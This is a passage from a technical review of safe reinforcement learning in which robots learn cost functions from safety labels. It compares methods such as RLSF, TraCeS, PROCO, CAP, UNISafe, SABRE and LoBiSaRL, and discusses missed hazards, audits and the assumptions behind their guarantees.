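In each comparison, the known-cost figure comes from the best of several training runs, because Chirra and colleagues wanted an upper bound to aim for, while the learned-cost figure is the mean of six runs. The table therefore makes the learned cost look worse than it was.

Point Circle has the largest gap in violations between the learned and known costs. In this task, a robot earns reward for circling and must not cross two vertical boundaries. With the learned cost, about nine or ten of the 500 steps in an episode are unsafe (1.9 percent), compared with two for the best run with the known cost. If the guarantee held exactly, missed hazards could not explain the gap. Chirra and colleagues plotted the predicted cost against the true cost for this task and found that the prediction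 was slightly too high overall. That makes a large blind spot unlikely but doesn't exclude a small one, because false alarms can outweigh missed hazards in the total. The unsafe steps may also come from the algorithm, which left some violations even with the true cost.

The labels were unusually good and plentiful. A script computed all of them from the true cost, so they contain no human error. Chirra and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work. In the Goal and Push tasks, the robot touches small obstacles so briefly that a label for a whole run gives little information about which step was unsafe, so the script labelled every step. In Point Goal, it labelled about 7,900 runs of 1,000 steps each, or 7.9 million steps. A person working at 0.8 seconds per frame, the pace of the human overseer in Pong, would need 73 days without a break to label them.

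Labelling every step also removes the protection that false alarms provide. When one label covers a whole run, the learned cost flags some safe steps as unsafe, and this margin can offset some missed hazards. With a label for every step, the theory predicts no false alarms and so no margin. Missed hazards seem to do most to push the true cost over the limit in the tasks with small obstacles.

Chirra and colleagues treat the margin mainly as lost reward. In Car Circle, they raised the cost limit by a fixed amount to compensate for the false alarms, and larger increases gave better performance. Their guarantee holds only if the increase is no larger than the overestimate, which a designer can't calculate in advance. If the classifier also misses hazards, the safe increase is even smaller.

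### Why a frozen classifier worked on another robot

The best evidence against exploitation comes from a transfer experiment. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost while training a Point robot, a simple simulated vehicle, then froze that cost and used it to train a four-legged Doggo robot from scratch. The classifier received only readings of the surroundings, such as the distance to a boundary, and nothing about the robot's own motion.

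| Doggo's task | Reward, true cost | Reward, transferred cost | True violations or cost, true cost | True violations or cost, transferred cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2.69 | 2.00 | 0.63% | 0.18% |
| Goal (limit 40) | 1.45 | 1.20 | 40.9 | 37.3 |

In both tasks, the Doggo robot was at least as safe with the frozen classifier as with the true cost. Both columns are means over three training runs. The difference in the Goal task is well within the spread between runs. In the Circle task it is larger than the reported standard errors, so the frozen classifier probably made the robot more cautious there.

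Ibarz and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which they froze a learned reward and trained a new Atari agent against it, but their results were much worse in three games. Several differences could explain why. The Doggo robot's reward was correct, so errors in the classifier could change only its penalties. The hazards were also simple. In the Circle task, danger depends on which side of a boundary the robot is on, much as it depended on the paddle's height in Pong. The Point robot had probably supplied labelled examples from both sides by the end of its training.

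The Doggo robot may also have been a weak optimizer. It is the hardest of the benchmark's robots to control, and even with the true cost its reward in the Circle task was 2.69, compared with 45.3 for the best Point robot. Rewards may not be strictly comparable between bodies, but a robot that barely circles has little chance of finding an error in the classifier that would raise its reward. Its lower reward under the transferred cost suggests that false alarms held it back further. A harder test would train the classifier on Doggo, then freeze it and use it to train the faster robot.

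While labelling continues, blind spots may also be temporary because the policy visits them. Chirra and colleagues found that policies became too cautious when RLSF kept only about two rounds of past labels. They suggest that the policy avoids places where the learned cost is too high, so nobody labels those places again and the error stays. Where the learned cost is too low, the policy visits and receives feedback that corrects the error. This would leave a learned cost with more false alarms than missed hazards. However, the correction happens only if the visit triggers a request for feedback, and RLSF doesn't request feedback on a run made up of familiar states. The robot also has to enter the hazard before anyone can correct the error.

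### Learning from approved and rejected runs

RLSF requires a known cost limit, but the agent in *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) receives neither the cost nor the limit. It learns from labels that indicate whether a run, or the part of it up to some checkpoint, has stayed acceptable. The paper assumes that once a run becomes unacceptable, nothing the agent does later can make it acceptable again.

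A recurrent network reads the run step by step and outputs a factor fₜ between 0 and 1 for each step. The product of the factors so far is the estimated probability that the run is still acceptable. The cost of a step is −log fₜ. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3 in one step, the factor is one third and the cost is about 1.1. If the designers want at least a share d of runs to be acceptable, the constraint becomes

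E[ Σₜ −log fₜ ] ≤ −log d

With d = 0.9, the value in the main experiments, the limit is 0.105, which is strict. If one run in 20 has an estimated probability of 0.1 of being acceptable and the rest have an estimated probability of 1, the average cost is 0.115, which exceeds the limit. The average of a logarithm is never above the logarithm of the average, so a policy that meets the limit has an average estimated probability of at least d. This guarantee extends to real acceptability only if we also assume that the network is accurate on the runs the current policy produces. A blind spot violates this assumption, as it does the one behind RLSF.

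Low and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with a true cost limit of 25 and reran RLSF alongside it. They report means for every method, so this comparison is fairer than the one that used best runs. Eight of the tasks can be counted.

| Method | What it knows | Tasks with mean true cost above 25 | Highest mean true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | cost and limit | 3 of 8 | 29.1 |
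| CPPO-PID, with a steadier multiplier | cost and limit | 1 of 8 | 29.4 |
| RLSF | limit | 1 of 8 | 33.8 |
| Simple network that learns cost and limit | neither | 5 of 8 | 284.2 |
| TraCeS | neither | 0 of 8 | 24.1 |

In seven of the eight tasks, RLSF had a lower true cost than PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true cost, often by a wide margin. In Walker2d, RLSF's cost was 0.3 and PPO-Lagrangian's was 10.3. The exception was a Car Circle task, where RLSF averaged 33.8 with a standard deviation of 41.7. Because costs cannot be negative, a spread that large means that at least one training run ended far over the limit. A designer who trains only one robot could get such a run even when the mean is near the limit.

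The simple network did worst. Its policies averaged a true cost of 284 in Hopper and 100 in HalfCheetah, although it received 6,000 labelled runs in each task, about twice as many as TraCeS. PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost averaged 29 and 2 in the same tasks, so the main problem was the learned cost rather than the algorithm. The network may have missed hazards or learned too generous a limit, but we can't tell which from the final cost.

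In Walker2d, the estimator from Low and colleagues gave runs a high probability of being acceptable when their true cost was below the limit. That probability dropped rapidly above the limit, and the estimates were most uncertain near it. Low and colleagues also checked for false alarms and found that the estimator assigned less cost to steps with a true cost of zero than it assigned on average over the run. A check for missed hazards would count the finished policy's runs that break the limit but that the estimator accepts.

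Individual missed steps are harder to define under a limit of 25, because the first unsafe step in a run is permissible and the estimator can rightly assign it almost no cost. Once a run has been rejected, further unsafe steps don't change its label. A run with 26 unsafe steps and one with 260 both count as one rejected run, so the labels give the agent little reason to prefer the first. Low and colleagues therefore describe their step costs as signals for control, not as a recovery of the hidden true cost.

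Runs are more likely to be chosen for labelling when their estimated cost varies widely relative to its average, so a run that the estimator accepts with little variation is unlikely to be chosen, even if it is unsafe. A small study with human labels gives some reassurance about label noise. A person judged whether a simulated HalfCheetah fell within 150 steps, and with 100 labelled runs per training run, TraCeS avoided violations more often than RLSF or the simple network.

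### A cost function written to be too strict

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* presents PROCO, which starts from recorded data with the unsafe steps removed. A language model writes PROCO's cost function as a short program and revises it to catch 100 known unsafe samples and to flag some safe ones. The researchers fit this program to labelled examples and then freeze it, so it can miss hazards in the same way as a network trained on labels.

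In a task where the robot must stay at least 0.3 metres from hazards, the first program used that distance, the second doubled it, and the third used 0.45 metres. In Walker2d, where a robot must not exceed a set speed, a program with a 5 percent safety margin still missed two of the 100 unsafe samples. The program followed its description correctly, but its sensor inputs record the speed only at the end of each step, and the robot can break the limit partway through.

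PROCO also learns a model of how the robot moves and uses it to generate steps from recorded states into unsafe ones. These steps train a value function to identify states that look safe but lead inevitably to an unsafe one. The researchers added PROCO to three existing algorithms and measured the true cost in 17 simulated tasks. In the table, a cost of 1 or less counts as safe.

| Base algorithm | Safe tasks, alone | Safe tasks, with PROCO | Mean true cost, alone | Mean true cost, with PROCO | Mean reward, alone | Mean reward, with PROCO |
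|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2 | 8 | 6.99 | 1.44 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 | 12 | 4.96 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 | 15 | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Every recorded state had a cost of zero, so the algorithms alone had no training signal about hazards, and their policies entered unsafe states in pursuit of reward. Adding PROCO made the policies far safer but reduced their reward by between half and nearly three quarters.

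Without the request for a stricter program, FISOR's mean true cost with PROCO rose from 0.60 to 1.51. In one task where a Point robot pushes a box, it rose from 0.30 to 3.98. Part of the increase may come from hazards that the looser program missed. But a stricter program also helps the value function by placing the danger fewer imagined steps away, where the learned model of motion is more reliable. With the cost function unchanged, imagining five steps ahead instead of one raised the mean true cost to 4.41. The true cost of a finished policy therefore also depends heavily on the motion model, which makes it a poor measure of how many hazards the cost function misses.

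The researchers came closer to such a measure by comparing PROCO's value function with one trained on many additional unsafe samples. Almost no states were classified as safe by PROCO's function and unsafe by the second. However, this compares one learned model of future danger with another, and the paper does not say whether the states include those that the finished policy visits. PROCO's policies also learn mainly by imitating recorded actions, which keeps them near the data and gives them less freedom to find a blind spot than a robot that learns by trial and error.

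## Can a designer detect or rule out missed hazards?

The benchmark papers use a simulator to compare predicted and true cost. A designer whose robot works on real streets can make a similar comparison on a smaller scale by having people relabel states that the current policy visits and the classifier called safe. This audit detects common missed hazards but cannot rule out rare ones. The designer can also make the classifier stricter, add cost wherever the models are unsure, or meet the assumptions of a theorem that rules out unsafe actions.

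### What a clean audit proves

Suppose a fraction p of the states that the classifier calls safe are unsafe. The chance that n independent draws contain none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest rate that a clean audit leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Labelled states, none of them a missed hazard | Upper bound on the rate | Upper bound per 1,000-step episode |
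|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

At the Pong overseer's pace of 0.8 seconds per frame, 300 labels take four minutes and 30,000 take nearly seven hours. If the labellers find one missed hazard among 300 states, the bound rises to about 1.6 percent, or 16 missed hazards per episode.

The formula requires independent draws, but states from one episode are not independent, because each depends on what the robot did before. Suppose the robot takes a dangerous route in 2 percent of its runs, and the classifier misses the danger for half of each such run, so the overall miss rate is 1 percent. If the auditors take one random state from each of 300 runs, they find no misses only 5 percent of the time. If they take 100 states from each of three runs, they find no misses 94 percent of the time, because usually none of the three runs took that route.

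Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) face the same problem when they calibrate a warning threshold in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. They reduce each run to a single number and count runs instead of steps.

Sampling single states is also a poor way to find a hazard that lasts an instant. If 20 percent of runs hit the low chain and each collision takes up one step in 1,000, then one state in 5,000 is a missed hazard, and a random sample of 300 states has a 6 percent chance of including one. An auditor who watched 14 whole runs would have a 96 percent chance of seeing a collision.

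The bound holds only for the policy that produced the states. If the designers audit 20 times during training and want 95 percent confidence in all the results together, each audit needs about 600 labels instead of 300 for the same 1 percent bound. The bound also covers only hazards the labellers recognize, so it would not cover black ice that looks like wet tarmac. Targeted searches, such as RLSF's questions about novel runs or the pre-training check in *CriticHack*, may find a hazard with fewer labels, but they don't give this kind of bound because they don't sample states at random.

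### Accepting more false alarms

Designers can reduce missed hazards by lowering the classifier's cut-off, or by penalizing missed hazards more heavily than false alarms when they fit the classifier. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the second method in *Learning-based Adaptive Safety-Critical Control With Evolving Unsafe Regions*, for a simulated two-link arm that had to move its tip around stacked cargo. They labelled 5,792 points in and around the arm's two-dimensional workspace, of which roughly 1,560 were unsafe, and fitted a small network to the labels. The network's output B(x) is negative where it classifies the point x as unsafe. At each moment, the controller selects the motion closest to the planned one that keeps B from turning negative.

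The parameter c₁ sets the price of calling an unsafe point safe. The price of the opposite error, c₂, stays at 1.

| c₁ | Missed hazards | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 82 | 97.3% |
| 2 | 19 | 157 | 97.0% |
| 5 | 1 | 314 | 94.6% |
| 6.92 | 0 | 387 | 93.3% |
| 10 | 0 | 482 | 91.7% |

Moving from 1 to 2 removes 58 missed hazards but adds 75 false alarms. Removing the last missed hazard adds another 73. Accuracy falls throughout, so a designer who chose the most accurate version would get the one that misses 77 hazards.

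All these counts come from the points that the network was fitted to, and at those points a count of zero follows almost automatically from a high enough price. At a training point, the output is

B = −(1 + c₁)S + (1 + c₂)T

where S adds up the influence of the unsafe training points and T that of the safe ones. If S is positive at every unsafe training point, a large enough c₁ makes B negative at all of them. Hu and colleagues calculated that 6.92 was enough. They could probably have reached zero in the same way if nobody had labelled one of the stacks, and the network might then have called that stack safe.

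They also give a condition that covers the gaps between training points. If B changes by at most L per unit of distance and equals −b at an unsafe point, the network also classifies everything within b/L of that point as unsafe. It therefore misses no hazard if every unsafe state lies within this distance of a labelled unsafe point. To verify this, a designer needs to know how far the unsafe region extends, which is often what the classifier was supposed to learn.

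The number of points needed also grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. With the invented values b = 0.2 and L = 4, each point covers a radius of 0.05. Covering a unit square takes at least 128 points, and covering a ten-dimensional unit cube takes at least 4 trillion. A camera frame has thousands of dimensions, although the frames a robot encounters fill only a small part of that space.

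The cargo area expanded three times during the simulation. After each expansion, the researchers supplied several dozen new unsafe points, and the network adapted without full retraining. The network could not have learned where the new cargo was from c₁ alone.

A stricter cut-off also fails when the classifier rates a hazard as less dangerous than ordinary safe states. In the earlier speed example, the network's danger estimate falls as speed rises, from 73 percent at a standstill to almost zero at 5 metres per second. A cut-off low enough to flag 5 metres per second would also flag every lower speed, including standing still.

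### Adding cost where the data are thin

Pessimistic methods add cost to states that the model knows little about, without waiting for someone to label a hazard there. The traction planner in *EVORA* did this for unusual ground. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to an agent that trains inside a learned model of its environment. Their method, CAP, replaces the cost of each step with

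c(s, a) + γβ u(s, a)

Here u is at least as large as the error in the model's forecast of the next state, and β limits how much future cost can depend on that forecast. They prove that a policy that meets the cost limit under the raised cost also meets it in the real environment. For an environment with a countable set of |S| states and |A| actions, they show that

u(s, a) = √( |S| / (8 n(s, a)) × ln(4 |S| |A| / δ) )

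is large enough with probability 1 − δ, where n(s, a) counts how often the agent has tried action a in state s.

This formula is very strict. With 64 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, u is 0.89 after 100 visits and 0.09 after 10,000. If γ is 0.99 and a step costs at most 1, β can be as large as 100, so even after 10,000 visits the penalty is about 9 per step. Ma and colleagues note that such a penalty can leave no policy that meets the limit. In practice they use κu, with a rougher estimate of u, and adjust κ after each episode:

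κ ← max(0, κ + η (C(π) − d))

This has the same form as the update for the penalty multiplier. When the true cost is above the limit, the agent avoids unfamiliar places more strongly.

On 100 random grid worlds, no CAP policy exceeded the limit during training. Versions with a fixed κ did, and the version with no penalty did so most often. In a simulated running task with a speed limit, CAP broke the limit in an average of 1.7 of its 100 training episodes. PPO-Lagrangian reached a similar reward but broke the limit in 108 of 1,000. CAP did worse in a racing game played from images, where the car was never supposed to skid, and broke that limit in about 93 of its 200 training episodes.

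CAP estimates uncertainty about where the agent will end up and takes the cost signal from the environment. If a learned classifier supplied the cost instead, both of CAP's safeguards, the penalty and the κ update, would weaken. The penalty shrinks as visits accumulate, so a chain that the robot hits every day would soon carry almost no penalty. CAP would also update κ from the predicted cost. If the limit is 5, the predicted cost 3 and the true cost 20, κ would fall when it should rise.

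### Treating unfamiliar futures as failures

Seo and colleagues built a filter called UNISafe, which overrides a robot's actions when it expects trouble. A learned world model compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. One classifier recognizes known failures from the latent state. In addition, an ensemble of networks predicts the next latent state, and the method measures how much their predictions disagree. The measure, u, subtracts the noise that each network already expects, so that a random but familiar outcome does not count as unfamiliar. The safety margin is then

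min( ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) )

where ℓ(z) is the classifier's output, negative for a failure, κ is a fixed scale, and ε is a threshold. The margin is negative if the classifier recognizes a failure or if the disagreement exceeds ε. From this margin, a value function learns how close the robot will come to failure even if it does its best from now on. If that value is too low, a backup policy takes control.

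The method scores imagined transitions because a predicted state can look familiar even when the prediction is wrong. In one example, a simulated car drove towards an obstacle that was missing from the training data, and the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe, ordinary-looking spot.

In a related test, the training data contained 1,000 safe drives and no example of the unsafe area. UNISafe's value function correctly classified 95 percent of the unsafe states and 93 percent of the safe ones. This is good evidence that a filter can catch hazards nobody has labelled, at least where everything unfamiliar is also dangerous. But when the researchers raised the threshold ε by 0.3, the share of unsafe states correctly classified fell to 43 percent.

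They also tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, expected noise not subtracted | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but one run in five still failed. The researchers set the threshold ε from runs like those in the training data, so that a new run of the same kind seldom exceeds it. This statistical guarantee limits false alarms on familiar runs, but it doesn't address the remaining failures because it gives no estimate of how many dangerous situations will exceed the threshold.

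In September 2026, *When World Models Lie* reported how UNISafe behaves when its world model no longer matches the environment. A simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The researchers fed the world model delayed images or changed the length of its time steps. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of the methods compared, but it often stalled because the networks' disagreement repeatedly crossed the threshold and the backup policy kept taking over until time ran out. The paper suggests that the many possible contacts in this task make the networks disagree more often.

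In another test in the same paper, UNISafe was not cautious enough. Its networks were trained on 1,500 drives of a simulated car on a normal surface, and the car then entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks had all learned the old speed, so their predictions of the car's position agreed but were wrong. Their disagreement was no higher inside the slippery zone than outside it, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

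The paper's alternative is to measure the model's errors as they occur. After each step, the program compares the latent state it predicted with the one it infers from the new camera image. It then considers all latent states within some radius of the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value among them. The radius is a quantile of recent errors, capped at a maximum, and a parameter α sets which quantile:

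α ← α + 0.05 (0.2 − err)

where err is 1 if the latest error was larger than the radius and 0 otherwise. Each such miss lowers α by 0.04, which enlarges the radius, and each hit raises α by 0.01. Without the cap, the balance settles at about one miss in five steps.

In the slippery zone, the error rose at once, and the filter steered the car away. With the globe and the vase, the method had the highest success rate under the changed conditions and far fewer failures than the two methods that ignore disagreement. It also had more unfinished runs than under normal conditions, partly because the original controller had not learned how to resume after an intervention. The researchers also replayed recorded failures with delayed images on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. There, the method prevented twice as many failures as the best rival.

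The paper describes its method as reactive and without a formal safety guarantee. The filter can respond to an error only after making it, which may be too late if the first error causes a fall. The coverage theorem concerns how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and the filter's recovery actions can break that assumption.

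The method also relies on checking each forecast against the next camera image, but a cost classifier's outputs can't be checked without new labels. The closest equivalent is the audit, which uses the rate of missed hazards among relabelled states instead of the prediction error.

### When every model makes the same mistake

A designer could train several cost classifiers and raise the cost where they disagree. This catches hazards where the training data are consistent with different answers. In the navigation task with a hidden trap, asking about positions where four networks disagreed helped the agent.

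Networks trained on the same labels can also share an error. If five classifiers estimate the probability that the low chain is dangerous as 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.02, their average plus three standard deviations is about 0.04, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the chain still counts as safe. They would also agree on a wrong answer if they had all learned to detect bollards instead of chains, or if people had labelled every icy frame safe. Networks whose outputs drift to a constant in unfamiliar states tend to drift to the same constant, so they agree because they all lack information about those states. Training the classifiers on different sensors or on labels from different people would make shared errors less likely, but it would not help with a hazard missing from all the data.

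### Guarantees from safe and unsafe labels

Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, replace the ensemble with a set of candidate safety functions specified by the designers. After each round of labelling, their algorithm, SABRE, discards any candidate that contradicts a label. The agent may use a policy only if every remaining candidate classifies the policy's actions as safe. Between episodes, SABRE asks a person to label actions on which the candidates disagree, in states that the agent has already observed, so the agent can learn whether an action is safe without taking it. To find such actions, SABRE rewards the agent for reaching states where the candidates disagree.

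Suppose designers assume a delivery robot is safe up to some unknown speed limit, and 1 metre per second has been labelled safe and 3 unsafe. Any limit between them fits these labels, so the robot drives at up to 1 metre per second and the algorithm requests a label for 2. If each request is for the midpoint of the remaining range, ten labels narrow the range from 2 metres per second to about 2 millimetres per second. The number of labels needed therefore grows slowly as the designers demand a better policy. In Bennett and colleagues' bounds, it grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed loss of reward, while the number of episodes grows at least in proportion to 1/ε.

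On a small artificial task with five steps per episode and a linear safety rule, the SABRE agent took no unsafe actions in five runs of 7,000 episodes each. It requested labels for about 0.2 percent of the state-action pairs it encountered and ended with a near-optimal reward.

The proof requires a policy that is safe from every state, such as staying still for a cleaning robot. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, object that many machines have no such policy. If a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour is one metre from a brick wall, no action is safe. The agent has to avoid such states, so their algorithm, LoBiSaRL, checks whether safe actions will remain available until the end of the episode.

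The algorithm assumes that the probability of a state and action being safe depends on a weighted sum of known features. It estimates the unknown weights from labels, with a margin for error, and then subtracts the most the sum could fall in the remaining steps. That drop depends on how quickly the features can change and how far the agent departs from a known cautious policy, such as driving slowly at constant speed. The agent acts only if the result is above a threshold.

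The subtraction can be large. Suppose the sum is the log-odds of safety and could fall by 0.1 per step (an invented figure) even under the cautious policy. With 50 steps left, keeping each later step 99 percent safe requires starting with an action that is 99.993 percent safe.

Wachi and colleagues compared methods on 100 random grids, where moves went in the intended direction 80 percent of the time.

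| Agent | Reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | 1.00 | 26.8 |
| Checks only the current step | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| LoBiSaRL | 0.76 | 0.0 |

The researchers generated the safety rule for these grids from the same kind of model that the algorithm assumes, so the test confirms the theorem but does not show what happens when the assumption is false.

| Assumption | SABRE | LoBiSaRL | What can happen if it is false |
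|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the true safety rule | It is among the candidates | It is a weighted sum of known features, passed through a known curve | The algorithm is certain that a hazard is safe |
| Fallback | A policy that is safe in every state | A cautious policy that changes the state only a little at each step | The agent reaches a state with no safe action |
| Labels | Exact | Noisy, but with errors that average to zero | The algorithm discards the true rule, or learns the labellers' bias |
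| Gradual change | Not needed | Similar states and actions have similar features | Safety disappears faster than the algorithm allows for |

The first assumption matters most for blind spots. Suppose speeds up to 2 metres per second are safe on dry ground but only up to 0.5 on ice, and the designers' candidate rules depend only on speed. If all the labels come from dry days, every remaining candidate classifies 1 metre per second as safe. The robot drives at that speed on ice, and SABRE never requests a label for it because the candidates agree. LoBiSaRL has the same weakness if its features do not record ice. Its margin for error shrinks as data accumulate, so it becomes more confident in the wrong rule.

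Bennett and colleagues call this a major limitation, since their safety guarantee holds only if the candidates include the true rule and the fallback is safe. A designer could try to include the true rule by allowing many more candidates, such as every function that a large neural network can represent. But then, for almost any unlabelled frame, some candidate will fit all the labels and still classify that frame as unsafe. The candidates would disagree nearly everywhere, so the robot would rarely leave its fallback policy. The set has to be small enough for labels on some streets to determine what is safe on others, yet it must still contain a rule that accounts for ice, chains and whatever else can hurt the robot or the people around it.
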